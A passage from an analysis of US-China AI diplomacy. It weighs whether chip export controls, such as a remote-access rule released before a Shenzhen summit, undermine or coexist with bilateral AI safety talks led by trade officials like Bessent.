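Washington did not take that advice. It released the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen summit. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi welcomed Trump at the airport with a hug, and the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI.

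Similarly, in 2024 the Biden administration announced major controls on memory and chipmaking tools about two weeks after the Lima statement. So chip restrictions and modest AI agreements can coexist. Beijing may even have more reason to talk when it fears further restrictions. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option".

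These agreements have required little of either side, however, so they provide little evidence of whether China would accept real limits on its models while the US restricts China's access to chips. If the November session of the dialogue did not take place, the chip rule could be one reason, but so could scheduling conflicts or a lack of preparation.

McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander all want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, but the choice of negotiators makes that difficult. Fudan University researchers predicted in May that putting trade teams in charge of the AI dialogue would shift it towards export controls. Trade officials meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva channel lacked, but they are also used to trading concessions. If China offered to restrict its open models in return for better chips, Bessent would have to decide whether to treat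 the talks as a safety or a trade negotiation.
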